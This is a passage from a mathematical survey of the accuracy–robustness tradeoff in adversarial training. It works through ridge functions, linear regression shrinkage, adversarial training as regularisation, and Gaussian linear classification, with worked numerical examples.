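Whether every accurate predictor is steep can depend on the class of predictors. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses an earlier classification example in which the adversarial risk plus a power of the clean risk is at least 1 for every linear classifier. It attributes the conflict to the class being too rigid, since a more flexible classifier might have been both accurate and robust. If the true regression function is smooth and the class is rich enough to contain it, the premise fails for small $r$, because the true function is accurate and changes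 little under attack. This agrees with Peng and Yang's finding that the best adversarial rate over smooth functions is the clean rate plus a separate term for the attack.

### Polynomial ridge functions

Bahmani works out the inequality for a class in which every accurate predictor is steep. The predictors are ridge functions, meaning that they depend on the input only through one weighted sum of its coordinates. They have the form $g_\theta(x) = \langle\theta,x\rangle^p$ for a whole number $p$, and the data follow $Y = \langle\theta_\star,X\rangle^p + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$. If $p = 1$, this is linear regression.

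An attack can change the weighted sum $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ by up to $r\|\theta\|_*$. The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of $\theta$ for $\ell_2$ attacks, and the sum of its absolute coefficients for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Pushing the sum away from zero does the most damage, which gives the exact sharpness

$$S_r(g_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(|\langle\theta,X\rangle| + r\|\theta\|_*\bigr)^p - |\langle\theta,X\rangle|^p\Bigr]^2 .$$

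Robustness at a risk close to the noise level requires this quantity to be no larger than order $\sigma^2$. An accurate predictor cannot meet that requirement by shrinking $\theta$ towards zero, because it would no longer fit the signal. Let the inputs have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\mathrm{SNR}_p = \mathbb{E}\langle\theta_\star,X\rangle^{2p}/\sigma^2$ be the ratio of signal to noise. Bahmani concludes that, when the signal is strong, no predictor in the class is both accurate and robust if

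$$r \;\gg\; \min\left\{\frac{C_p^p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_*}{\mathrm{SNR}_p}},\;\; C_p\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_*}{\mathrm{SNR}_p^{1/p}}}\right\}, \qquad \lambda_* = \sup_{\vartheta\neq0}\frac{\vartheta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\vartheta}{\|\vartheta\|_*^2}.$$

The constant $C_p$ limits how heavy the tails of the inputs can be by comparing the moment of order $2p$ of any weighted sum with its standard deviation. For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and an $\ell_2$ attack, $\lambda_* = 1$ and the threshold is $\sigma/\|\theta_\star\|_2$, the radius at which the attack moves the prediction by as much as the noise typically moves the response.

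For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the same inputs, $\lambda_*$ is defined as the largest value of the ratio $\|\vartheta\|_2^2/\|\vartheta\|_1^2$, which is 1, reached when a single coefficient is nonzero. Bahmani instead gives $\lambda_* = 1/d$, which is the smallest value, reached when all coefficients have equal size. With $1/d$, the threshold falls as $d^{-1/2}$, so robustness would become harder as inputs gain coordinates, but this threshold is correct only for dense coefficients. With $d = 100$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\|\theta_\star\|_2 = 1$, the threshold is 0.05 if the signal is spread evenly over all the coordinates and 0.5 if it is all in one coordinate.

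The paper's remarks on the degree $p$ appear to conflict. The introduction suggests that a higher degree makes robustness harder, but the worked example ends with the claim that, for $p \ge 2$ and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the threshold is more restrictive when $p$ is smaller. These remarks can be checked exactly for Gaussian inputs with $\|\theta_\star\|_2 = 1$ and an $\ell_2$ attack. The table gives the threshold when the signal is strong enough that the first term of the minimum applies.

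| Degree $p$ | Bahmani's threshold at fixed noise, in units of $\sigma$ | Bahmani's threshold at fixed SNR, in units of $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}_p}$ | Threshold from the exact sharpness for small $r$, same units as the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 0.66 |

A higher degree $p$ makes robustness harder, whether the noise or the signal-to-noise ratio is held fixed. At fixed noise, the formula for the threshold reduces to $\sigma/p$, which falls as $p$ rises. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the formula rises from $p = 2$ onwards, but only because Bahmani's proof bounds the sharpness from below by replacing a high moment of $\langle\theta,X\rangle$ with a power of its variance. For Gaussian inputs, this understates the sharpness by a factor of 3 at $p = 3$ and 15 at $p = 4$. The exact sharpness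 for small $r$ is about $r^2p^2/(2p-1)$ times the signal, and the threshold it implies falls as the degree rises.

### A condition resembling a Poincaré inequality

The 2025 revision adds a necessary condition that does not depend on the polynomial form. It resembles the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary overall if it changes little locally. Pillaud-Vivien, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Estimation of the Poincaré constant and Application to Sampling Multimodal Distributions*, define the Poincaré constant of a distribution as the smallest $P$ for which

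$$\operatorname{Var} g(X) \;\le\; P\;\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(X)\|^2$$

holds for every function $g$ with square-integrable values and first derivatives. For a Gaussian distribution, $P$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

Bahmani replaces the gradient with the local sharpness. For halved squared loss, let $C_r$ be the largest value of $3\operatorname{Var} g(X)/S_r(g)$ over the class of predictors. Every predictor in the class then satisfies

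$$R_r(g) + (C_r+1)\,R_0(g) \;\ge\; \tfrac16\operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

If $Y$ varies a lot and $g$ predicts it well, then $g(X)$ must vary a lot too. By the definition of $C_r$, a predictor that varies overall must also change within the attack radius, and by the earlier inequality, those changes produce risk. Both risks can therefore stay close to the noise level only if $C_r$ is at least of the order of $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/\sigma^2$.

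For smooth predictors and small $r$, the sharpness is about $r^2$ times the average squared gradient, so $C_r$ is about $3P/r^2$. With standard Gaussian inputs, where $P = 1$, this suggests that $r$ cannot greatly exceed $\sigma$ divided by the standard deviation of $Y$. Bahmani's full version adds a penalty term and, with a suitable penalty, recovers the threshold for ridge functions.

Inputs that fall into separate clusters are much more favourable. If two clusters lie more than $2r$ apart, a predictor can take a different constant value around each. It then has positive variance and zero sharpness, so $C_r$ is infinite and the condition rules nothing out. Clusters that overlap slightly come close to this. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues cite a result that the Poincaré constant grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, the region of low probability between two regions of high probability.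 *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) derives similar growth for a mixture of two Gaussians. When both have unit variance, the exponential factor is about 90 for centres 3 units either side of the origin and about 270,000 for centres 5 units either side.

A large $C_r$ still does not guarantee robustness, because $C_r$ depends on the inputs and the class of predictors but not on the responses. Suppose the inputs form two distant clusters and the response changes steeply within each. Then $C_r$ is infinite for any class that includes the two-valued predictor, but every accurate predictor is steep where the data lie.

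## Linear regression and the shrinking of coefficients

A linear rule $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is equally steep everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant for Euclidean attacks is the length $\|\theta\|$ of its coefficient vector. With Gaussian inputs, the standard and adversarial risks both have exact formulas, so we can calculate whether accuracy and robustness conflict at the population level, and by how much.

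### The exact adversarial risk

Let the $d$ inputs be independent standard Gaussians and let $Y = \langle\theta_0,X\rangle + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. On a clean input the error of the rule is

$$e = Y - \langle\theta,X\rangle = \langle\theta_0-\theta,\,X\rangle + \xi .$$

This is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

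$$v^2 = \|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

The clean risk, scored against $Y$, is $v^2$. As in the earlier example with $f(x) = x$, an adversary who has seen $Y$ pushes the prediction away from it, here by $r\|\theta\|$. Since $\mathbb{E}|e| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,v \approx 0.80v$, the adversarial risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(|e| + r\|\theta\|\bigr)^2 = v^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; r\,\|\theta\|\,v + r^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

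Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, prove the same formula with both risks divided by $d$.

For a given length of $\theta$, the adversarial risk is lowest when $v$ is lowest, which happens when $\theta$ points in the same direction as $\theta_0$. Making $\theta$ longer than $\theta_0$ raises every term. The best rules therefore have the form $\theta = c\,\theta_0$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of shrinkage.

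With $\|\theta_0\| = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, as in the earlier example, the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of about 0.450. Multiplying them by 0.9 raises the clean risk by 0.010, to 0.2600, and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.011, to $0.2600 + 0.1465 + 0.0324 = 0.4389$.

| Multiple $c$ of the true coefficients | Clean risk | Adversarial risk against $Y$ | Adversarial risk against $f(x)$ |
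|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.040 |
| 0.95 | 0.253 | 0.441 | 0.054 |
| 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.439 | 0.067 |
| 0.80 | 0.290 | 0.453 | 0.117 |
| 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.000 |

When error is measured against $Y$, standard and adversarial risk conflict only for multiples of the true coefficients between 1 and about 0.91. Shrinking the coefficients further raises both risks. Javanmard and colleagues characterise the best multiple by a pair of equations, and solving them for this example also gives 0.909. When error is measured against $f(x)$, the true coefficients minimise both risks, so at this radius changing the target removes the conflict.

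### Why noise makes shrinking worthwhile

The slope of the adversarial risk at $c = 1$ explains the difference. Against $Y$ it is

$$\frac{d}{dc}\Big|_{c=1} = 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; r\,\sigma\,\|\theta_0\| + 2r^2\|\theta_0\|^2 ,$$

which is positive for every $r > 0$, so a slightly smaller $c$ always lowers the adversarial risk. The clean risk is at its minimum at $c = 1$ and therefore flat there. A small amount of shrinking costs almost nothing on clean inputs, while the terms that involve the attack fall in proportion to it.

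The conflict exists at every positive radius but is slight at small radii. As $r$ goes to zero, the best reduction $1-c$ is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,r\sigma/\|\theta_0\|$ and adds about $(2/\pi)r^2\sigma^2$ to the clean risk, so halving the radius divides this increase by about four. In this example, the radius of 0.2 is also well below Bahmani's threshold of 0.5.

Against the noiseless truth, $v$ is just $(1-c)\|\theta_0\|$, which rises as soon as $c$ drops below 1. The slope at $c = 1$ becomes

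$$2r\,\|\theta_0\|^2\Bigl(r - \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\Bigr).$$

As long as $r$ is below $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, the slope is negative and shrinking makes the adversarial risk worse. The risk is convex in $\theta$, so the true coefficients then minimise the adversarial risk as well as the clean risk. Beyond 0.80 the best multiple is

$$c = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\;r}{1 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;r + r^2},$$

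which equals 1/2 at $r = 1$ and reaches 0 at $r = \sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$. From there on no linear rule does better under attack than always predicting zero. These radii are less extreme than they look. A standard Gaussian input with 100 coordinates has a typical length of 10, so a radius of 0.80 is 8% of it.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) prove in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* that both thresholds exist, and their values for standard Gaussian inputs agree with this calculation. They remark that the risk against the noisy response has similar properties. That is true of the upper threshold, which still exists but moves to 1.12 in the example. Any noise removes the lower threshold, unless the adversary has not seen $Y$, in which case the noise only adds a constant to the risk.

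### The frontier, and how adversarial training approaches it

Javanmard and colleagues trace the frontier, meaning the pairs of clean and adversarial risk for which no linear rule can lower one without raising the other. They do this by minimising the adversarial risk plus $\lambda$ times the clean risk as $\lambda$ varies. Every solution is a multiple of $\theta_0$. In the case they plot, the signal and the noise have equal variance and $r = 0.5$. In units of that variance, the formula gives a clean risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05 at one end of the frontier, and a clean risk of 1.23 and an adversarial risk of 1.76 at the other. The conflict is much larger here than in the first example because the noise is as strong as the signal and the radius is more than twice as large.

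Javanmard and colleagues describe the frontier as a limit on any algorithm, regardless of computing power or sample size. Their proof covers only algorithms that return a linear rule, so it does not rule out a nonlinear rule that does better under attack.

A statistician who has only a sample must estimate $\theta_0$ as well as shrink it. Javanmard and colleagues study adversarial training when the number of observations $n$ and the number of coefficients $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $n/d$. The estimation error then converges to a predictable nonzero value. They solve the inner maximisation exactly, which turns the training loss into an average of $(|Y_i - \langle\theta,X_i\rangle| + r\|\theta\|)^2$. A theorem on Gaussian random matrices then reduces the $d$-dimensional problem to one in five scalar variables, whose solution gives both risks. Simulation results with $d = 1000$ were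 close to the predicted curves.

As $n/d$ grows, the curve that adversarial training achieves approaches the frontier, and in the limit it reaches every point on the frontier. Getting to a given point requires the right training radius, which may be smaller than the radius $r$ of the actual attack. By the formula for the population risk, training with unlimited data returns the multiple of $\theta_0$ that is best for the training radius. Raising that radius from 0 to $r$ lowers the multiple from 1 to the one that is best under the actual attack, which traces the whole frontier.

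With limited data, adversarial training can also lower the clean risk. When there are fewer observations than coefficients, Javanmard and colleagues find that the clean risk falls as the training radius increases from zero to moderate values. For $n/d > 1$ they expand the clean risk for small training radii. Write $k = n/d$, let $s^2$ and $V^2$ be $\sigma^2$ and $\|\theta_0\|^2$ divided by $d$, and let $r_{\text{train}}$ be the training radius. The clean risk divided by $d$ is then approximately

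$$\frac{s^2 k}{k-1} \;-\; 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{s^3 k^{3/2}}{(k-1)^2\sqrt{s^2 + V^2(k-1)}}\; r_{\text{train}} .$$

(The last line of the printed derivation omits the factor 2 from the line before it.) With $s = V = 1$, the clean risk for $k = 2$ starts at 2.00 and initially falls by 3.2 per unit of training radius. For $k = 10$, it starts at 1.11, initially falls by only 0.2 per unit, and soon begins to rise.

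A little adversarial training improves on ordinary least squares even on clean inputs, and the improvement fades as data accumulate. When data are scarce, the reduction in estimation error outweighs the conflict between robustness and accuracy in the population. But least squares is a weak benchmark when $n/d$ is small, because any sensible shrinking of the coefficients would improve on it.

### Unequal variances and the cost of estimation

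Shrinking all coefficients by the same factor is optimal only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and Euclidean attacks, Xing and colleagues show that the most robust coefficients are

$$\theta^* = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\,\theta_0 ,$$

where $\lambda$ depends on $r$, $\Sigma$ and $\theta_0$. This is the form of ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty on the squared length of $\theta$ to the least-squares loss. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the coefficient of an input with variance $s_j^2$ shrinks by the factor $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an input of variance 1 keeps 99% of its coefficient and an input of variance 0.01 keeps half.

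The reason is that an input that hardly varies contributes little to accuracy, yet the adversary can move it as far as any other. Such inputs also make the conflict start at a smaller $r$. When error is measured against the noiseless truth, the true coefficients remain optimal up to $r = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|\theta_0\|/\sqrt{\theta_0^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\theta_0}$. For two inputs with equal coefficients and variances 1 and 0.01, this threshold is 0.11, compared with 0.80 if both variances are 1.

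The dependence on $\Sigma$ makes the robust coefficients harder to learn. Xing and colleagues prove that, for some attack radius, the worst-case squared error of any estimate of $\theta^*$ is at least of the order of

$$\max\left\{\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n},\; \frac{d\,B^2}{n}\right\},$$

where $B$ is an upper bound on $\|\theta_0\|$. Without noise, least squares recovers $\theta_0$ exactly once there are at least $d$ observations, and the first term is zero. The second term stays, because the statistician still has to estimate $\Sigma$ from the sample. If the noise is about as strong as the signal, the two terms have the same order and robustness does not slow the rate.

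A two-stage estimator attains this bound when $d$ grows slowly enough relative to $n$. It first estimates $\theta_0$ and $\Sigma$ by ordinary methods, then substitutes the estimates into the formula for $\theta^*$. The first-stage method can matter a great deal. Xing and colleagues simulated 300 coefficients, of which 10 were nonzero, with 200 observations, a known covariance matrix and an attack radius of 1. The best possible adversarial risk was 0.78. The two-stage estimator had a risk of 2.71 when it started from least squares, worse than the 1.89 of always predicting zero. Its risk was 0.99 when it started from the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

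### Attacks measured in other norms

The formula for the adversarial risk holds for any norm if we replace the Euclidean length with the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$, which for $\ell_\infty$ attacks is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The best way to shrink the coefficients depends on the norm.

Suppose one coefficient is 1 and another hundred are 0.02 each. The inputs are independent with variance 1, the target has no noise, and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can move every input by up to 0.2. The absolute coefficients sum to 3, so predicting with the true coefficients has an adversarial risk of $(0.2\times3)^2 = 0.36$. Shrinking all the coefficients by a common factor does not reduce this risk. Setting the hundred small ones to zero reduces it to 0.14, while raising the clean risk from 0 to 0.04. This helps because the small coefficients contribute only 4% of the signal's variance but two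 thirds of the amount by which the adversary can shift the prediction.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove that the ratio of the best uniformly shrunk rule's adversarial risk to that of the best linear rule can grow without bound as $d$ increases, even when the attack radius goes to zero. For uncorrelated inputs under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they recommend soft-thresholding, which moves each coefficient towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the variance of its input, stopping at zero.

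Soft-thresholding minimises a simpler expression, $(\|\theta-\theta_0\|_\Sigma + r\|\theta\|_*)^2$, where $\|u\|_\Sigma^2 = u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma u$ is the clean error from a discrepancy $u$ in the coefficients. This expression is always between 1 and $2/(1+\sqrt{2/\pi}) \approx 1.11$ times the true adversarial risk. Minimising it therefore gives an adversarial risk within 11% of the optimum for any norm, apart from the error in estimating $\theta_0$ and $\Sigma$.

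An even simpler method for Euclidean attacks is to run gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss and stop early. Starting from zero with standard Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, gradient descent passes through $c\theta_0$ for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so it passes through the most robust rule on its way to the most accurate one. For other covariance matrices, Scetbon and Dohmatob show that some point on the path has at most 1.69 times the lowest adversarial risk.

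In a second paper, *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) study how robust a rule can be if its clean risk may exceed the minimum by only a given amount. They measure risk against noisy labels and obtain an explicit answer up to constant factors. Minimising $\|\theta-\theta_0\|_\Sigma^2 + r^2\|\theta\|_*^2$ gives nearly the lowest adversarial risk, so for Euclidean attacks $r^2$ can serve as the ridge penalty. They call this rule's excess clean risk the free-lunch threshold. Allowing a larger excess cannot reduce the adversarial risk by more than a constant factor. If the allowed excess is smaller, the penalty must also be smaller, which makes the rule less robust.

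In the example with $r = 0.2$, a penalty of $r^2 = 0.04$ multiplies the coefficients by 0.96 and gives an adversarial risk of 0.442, close to the optimum of 0.439. But the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.450, which is also within a constant factor of the optimum, so the theorem is too coarse to show this small conflict.

Large conflicts do occur. Dohmatob and Scetbon consider inputs of variance $1/d$, with $k$ coefficients equal to 1 and the rest zero. With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ and no noise, the true coefficient vector has length 10. At a Euclidean radius of 0.1, about a tenth of the typical length of an input, the true rule therefore has an adversarial risk of 1. Always predicting zero has a risk of 0.01, the variance of the signal. Any rule that captures at least three quarters of that variance must have a coefficient vector of length at least 5, and hence an adversarial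 risk of at least 0.25. Rescaling the inputs to variance 1 changes the radius to 10, far above 1.25, the radius at which predicting zero becomes optimal.

### Adversarial training as regularisation

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the training loss to keep a fitted rule simple. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show how closely adversarial training resembles it. Expanding the training loss gives

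$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2 \;+\; 2r\|\theta\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |e_i| \;+\; r^2\|\theta\|_*^2 , \qquad e_i = Y_i - \langle\theta,X_i\rangle .$$

The first term is the ordinary squared loss, and the other two penalise large coefficients. The result resembles ridge regression under Euclidean attacks and the lasso under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost identical to the lasso's as the strength of the penalty varied. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the solutions coincide if the responses are positive, the inputs are centred and the fitted coefficients are small enough.

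Adversarial training and ridge regression behave differently when the radius $r$ is large or very small. Ridge regression never shrinks the coefficients to zero, but adversarial training does once $r$ reaches $\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|/\|Y\|_1$, where $X$ and $Y$ now hold the whole sample. For Euclidean attacks in the example with $\sigma = 0.5$, this ratio approaches 1.12 as the sample grows, which is the same upper threshold as before. When $r$ is very small and there are more coefficients than observations, adversarial training fits the training data exactly, so it is an interpolating estimator.

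The middle term of the loss is proportional to the average size of the errors, so noisier data automatically lead to more shrinking. This is useful in practice because guaranteeing a good fit with the lasso requires setting the penalty in proportion to the noise level, which is usually unknown. For $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound of the same order as the lasso's on the clean prediction error at the training inputs, using a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ that does not depend on the noise level.

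A radius chosen in this way goes to zero as the sample grows, and so does the shrinking. Someone defending against an attack of fixed size has to keep the radius at that size, so the shrinking remains however large the sample becomes.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to curved functions. Kernel methods fit a linear rule to transformed inputs, possibly infinitely many. Finding the worst shift of the original input is generally intractable for such a rule, so the adversary in training perturbs the transformed inputs instead. The loss at each point is then $(|Y_i - g(X_i)| + \rho\|g\|)^2$, where $\rho$ is the maximum size of the perturbation in the transformed space and the norm $\|g\|$ of the fitted function replaces the length of the coefficient vector. This loss is at least as large as the loss under any input shift that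 moves the transformed input by at most $\rho$.

They tested the method on a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, with attacks on the original inputs. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variance the predictions explain. $R^2$ is negative if the predictions do worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, radius 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 0.1 |
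|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned on clean data | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial, $\rho$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Replacing kernel ridge regression with adversarial training at the default radius made the predictions far more robust without reducing clean accuracy, so the ridge fit was fragile because of how it was trained. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered clean $R^2$ by 0.18 and raised $R^2$ under the $\ell_\infty$ attack by 0.12. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, the larger radius lowered $R^2$ too. A radius that is too large for the attack thus lowers both clean and robust accuracy, just as multiples below 0.91 raised both risks in the Gaussian example.

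## Linear classification with many weak features

A linear classifier predicts the label 1 or −1 from the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle - c$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $c$ is a threshold. Multiplying $w$ and $c$ by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the uniform shrinking that helps in regression achieves nothing here. To become more robust, a linear classifier has to change the relative sizes of its weights or move its threshold. Under an attack of radius $r$ it labels an input correctly when

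$$y\,(\langle w,x\rangle - c) > r\|w\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is again the dual norm. Most of the results in this section concern conflicts at the population level.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues construct a classification problem with two equally likely labels. One strong feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The $d$ weak features are independent Gaussians with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the sign of any one weak feature matches it 51.2% of the time.

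Averaging the weak features gives a much better predictor than the strong feature. The average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, which gives a clean accuracy of 99.87%.

Now suppose an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can move every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature changes its mean to $-0.03y$, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 100 because the errors in different features cancel, but it does not reduce a shift in the same direction in every feature. The strong feature only takes the values 1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

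Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier, linear or not, escapes this conflict. If $r \ge 2\eta$, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The proof rests on the fact that the shifted weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. Say that the features disagree if the weak ones follow the distribution for one label and the strong one has the sign of the other. On clean data the features disagree with probability $1-p$, and the weak ones are then right. Under attack they disagree with probability $p$, and the strong one is right. Let $v$ be the probability that the classifier sides with the strong feature when they disagree, and let $u$ be the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. Then

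$$\text{clean error} = pu + (1-p)v, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)u + pv .$$

Since $p \ge 1/2$, the accuracy under attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a clean error of 1% caps robust accuracy at 19%. Tsipras and colleagues give the same figure, and a cap of 76% for a clean accuracy of 96%. If the average of the weak features is almost perfect on clean data, a classifier that follows the strong feature with probability 1/5 and the average otherwise nearly reaches the 19% cap. The best attainable pairs therefore lie close to a straight line from 100% clean and 0% robust accuracy to 95% on both. Along this line, giving up one point of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy by as much as 19 points.

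Ordinary training does not give up clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues study a support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted with the hinge loss, for $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p \le 0.975$. Minimising the expected clean loss gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial loss sets every weak weight to zero, so both accuracies equal $p$.

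### What the construction assumes

The conflict requires an imperfect strong feature. If $p = 1$, that feature predicts every label correctly even under attack. Maximizing robust accuracy never requires giving up more than $1-p$ in clean accuracy, because the strong feature alone achieves $p$. With $p = 0.999$, the cap on robust accuracy still falls to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%, but the conflict is confined to the last 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy.

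The shift also has to be large relative to the signal in each weak feature. At $r = 0.01$, the weak features keep a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct label, and their average still predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time under attack, more often than the strong feature does. Once $r$ reaches $\eta = 0.03$, the adversary can remove the weak signal completely, so no classifier can have robust accuracy above $p$. The conflict therefore also exists for $r$ between $\eta$ and $2\eta$, where the theorem does not apply.

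Whether 0.06 is a small shift depends on the norm. It is small compared with each feature's noise standard deviation of 1. But shifting 10,000 features by 0.06 each moves the input a Euclidean distance of 6, which equals the distance between the weak features' mean vectors for the two labels. An adversary limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.06 would have almost no effect.

Finally, the theorem scores each prediction against the original input's label. If the attack changed the 10,000 quantities themselves, rather than only a record of them, the weak features would be indistinguishable from those of the other class, and the original label would often be wrong. Scoring against the most likely label at the moved input removes the conflict, as it does in regression.

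### Unequal classes move the threshold

The same construction contains a simpler problem. Once the strong feature is known, the classifier has to decide between two Gaussian distributions, one with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, solve this kind of problem exactly for Euclidean attacks. In their model the input has mean $y\mu$ and independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and the label is 1 with probability $\pi$. For $r < \|\mu\|$, the most robust classifier predicts 1 when

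$$\langle\mu,x\rangle\Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{\|\mu\|}\Bigr) > \frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} .$$

At $r = 0$ this is the Bayes classifier. The attack in effect moves each class mean a distance $r$ towards the other, and the most robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for these closer means. Its weights keep the same direction, but the threshold is multiplied by $1/(1-r/\|\mu\|)$. When the classes are equally likely, the threshold is zero, so the original Bayes classifier is also the most robust one. Otherwise the two classifiers differ.

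Using a flexible model such as a neural network does not remove this conflict. An attack enlarges the set of misclassified inputs by a margin of width $r$. Among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged this way. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to show that, for any classifier, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and attacked inputs.

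Their example has $\|\mu\| = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and a rare class with probability 0.2. Evaluating their formulas gives the following risks.

| Rule | Clean risk | Adversarial risk | Clean error on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, threshold 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Most robust classifier, threshold 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always predict the common class | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100% |

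The most robust classifier loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy, a much worse tradeoff than in the construction with the strong feature. All of the lost clean accuracy comes from the rare class. Even with no attack, the robust classifier mislabels nearly two thirds of that class, while the error rate on the common class falls from 4.5% to 0.9%.

With three classes, the effect can be more abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues place one-dimensional Gaussians at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, with class probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but a rule that never predicts the middle class has a lower adversarial risk, because an adversary can push inputs from that class across either boundary. In such problems, the most robust classifier can also change discontinuously as the parameters vary.

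*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that the best linear rule is also best among all classifiers for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on unequal Gaussian classes. Applied to the weak features above, this result shows how the most robust rule changes with the radius $r$. Without an attack, the Bayes classifier predicts against the strong feature when the average of the weak ones contradicts it by more than 0.005. For the most robust rule, this threshold rises to 0.010 at $r = 0.015$ and 0.147 at $r = 0.029$. A contradiction larger than 0.147 practically never occurs, so at that radius the rule follows the strong feature.

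### Equal classes can conflict too

Dobriban and colleagues' result that equal classes have no conflict depends on the Euclidean norm and on equal variances. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, treat equal classes with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and any norm. Restating an earlier result, they show that the best robust weights are

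$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z),$$

where $z$ is the shift within the attack radius that brings the two classes closest together, measured relative to the noise. For a Euclidean attack and equal variances, $z$ points along $\mu$ and the direction of the weights does not change. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack and independent features of variance 1, subtracting $z$ moves each coordinate of $\mu$ towards zero by $r$, stopping at zero. This is the soft-thresholding that Scetbon and Dohmatob recommend for regression.

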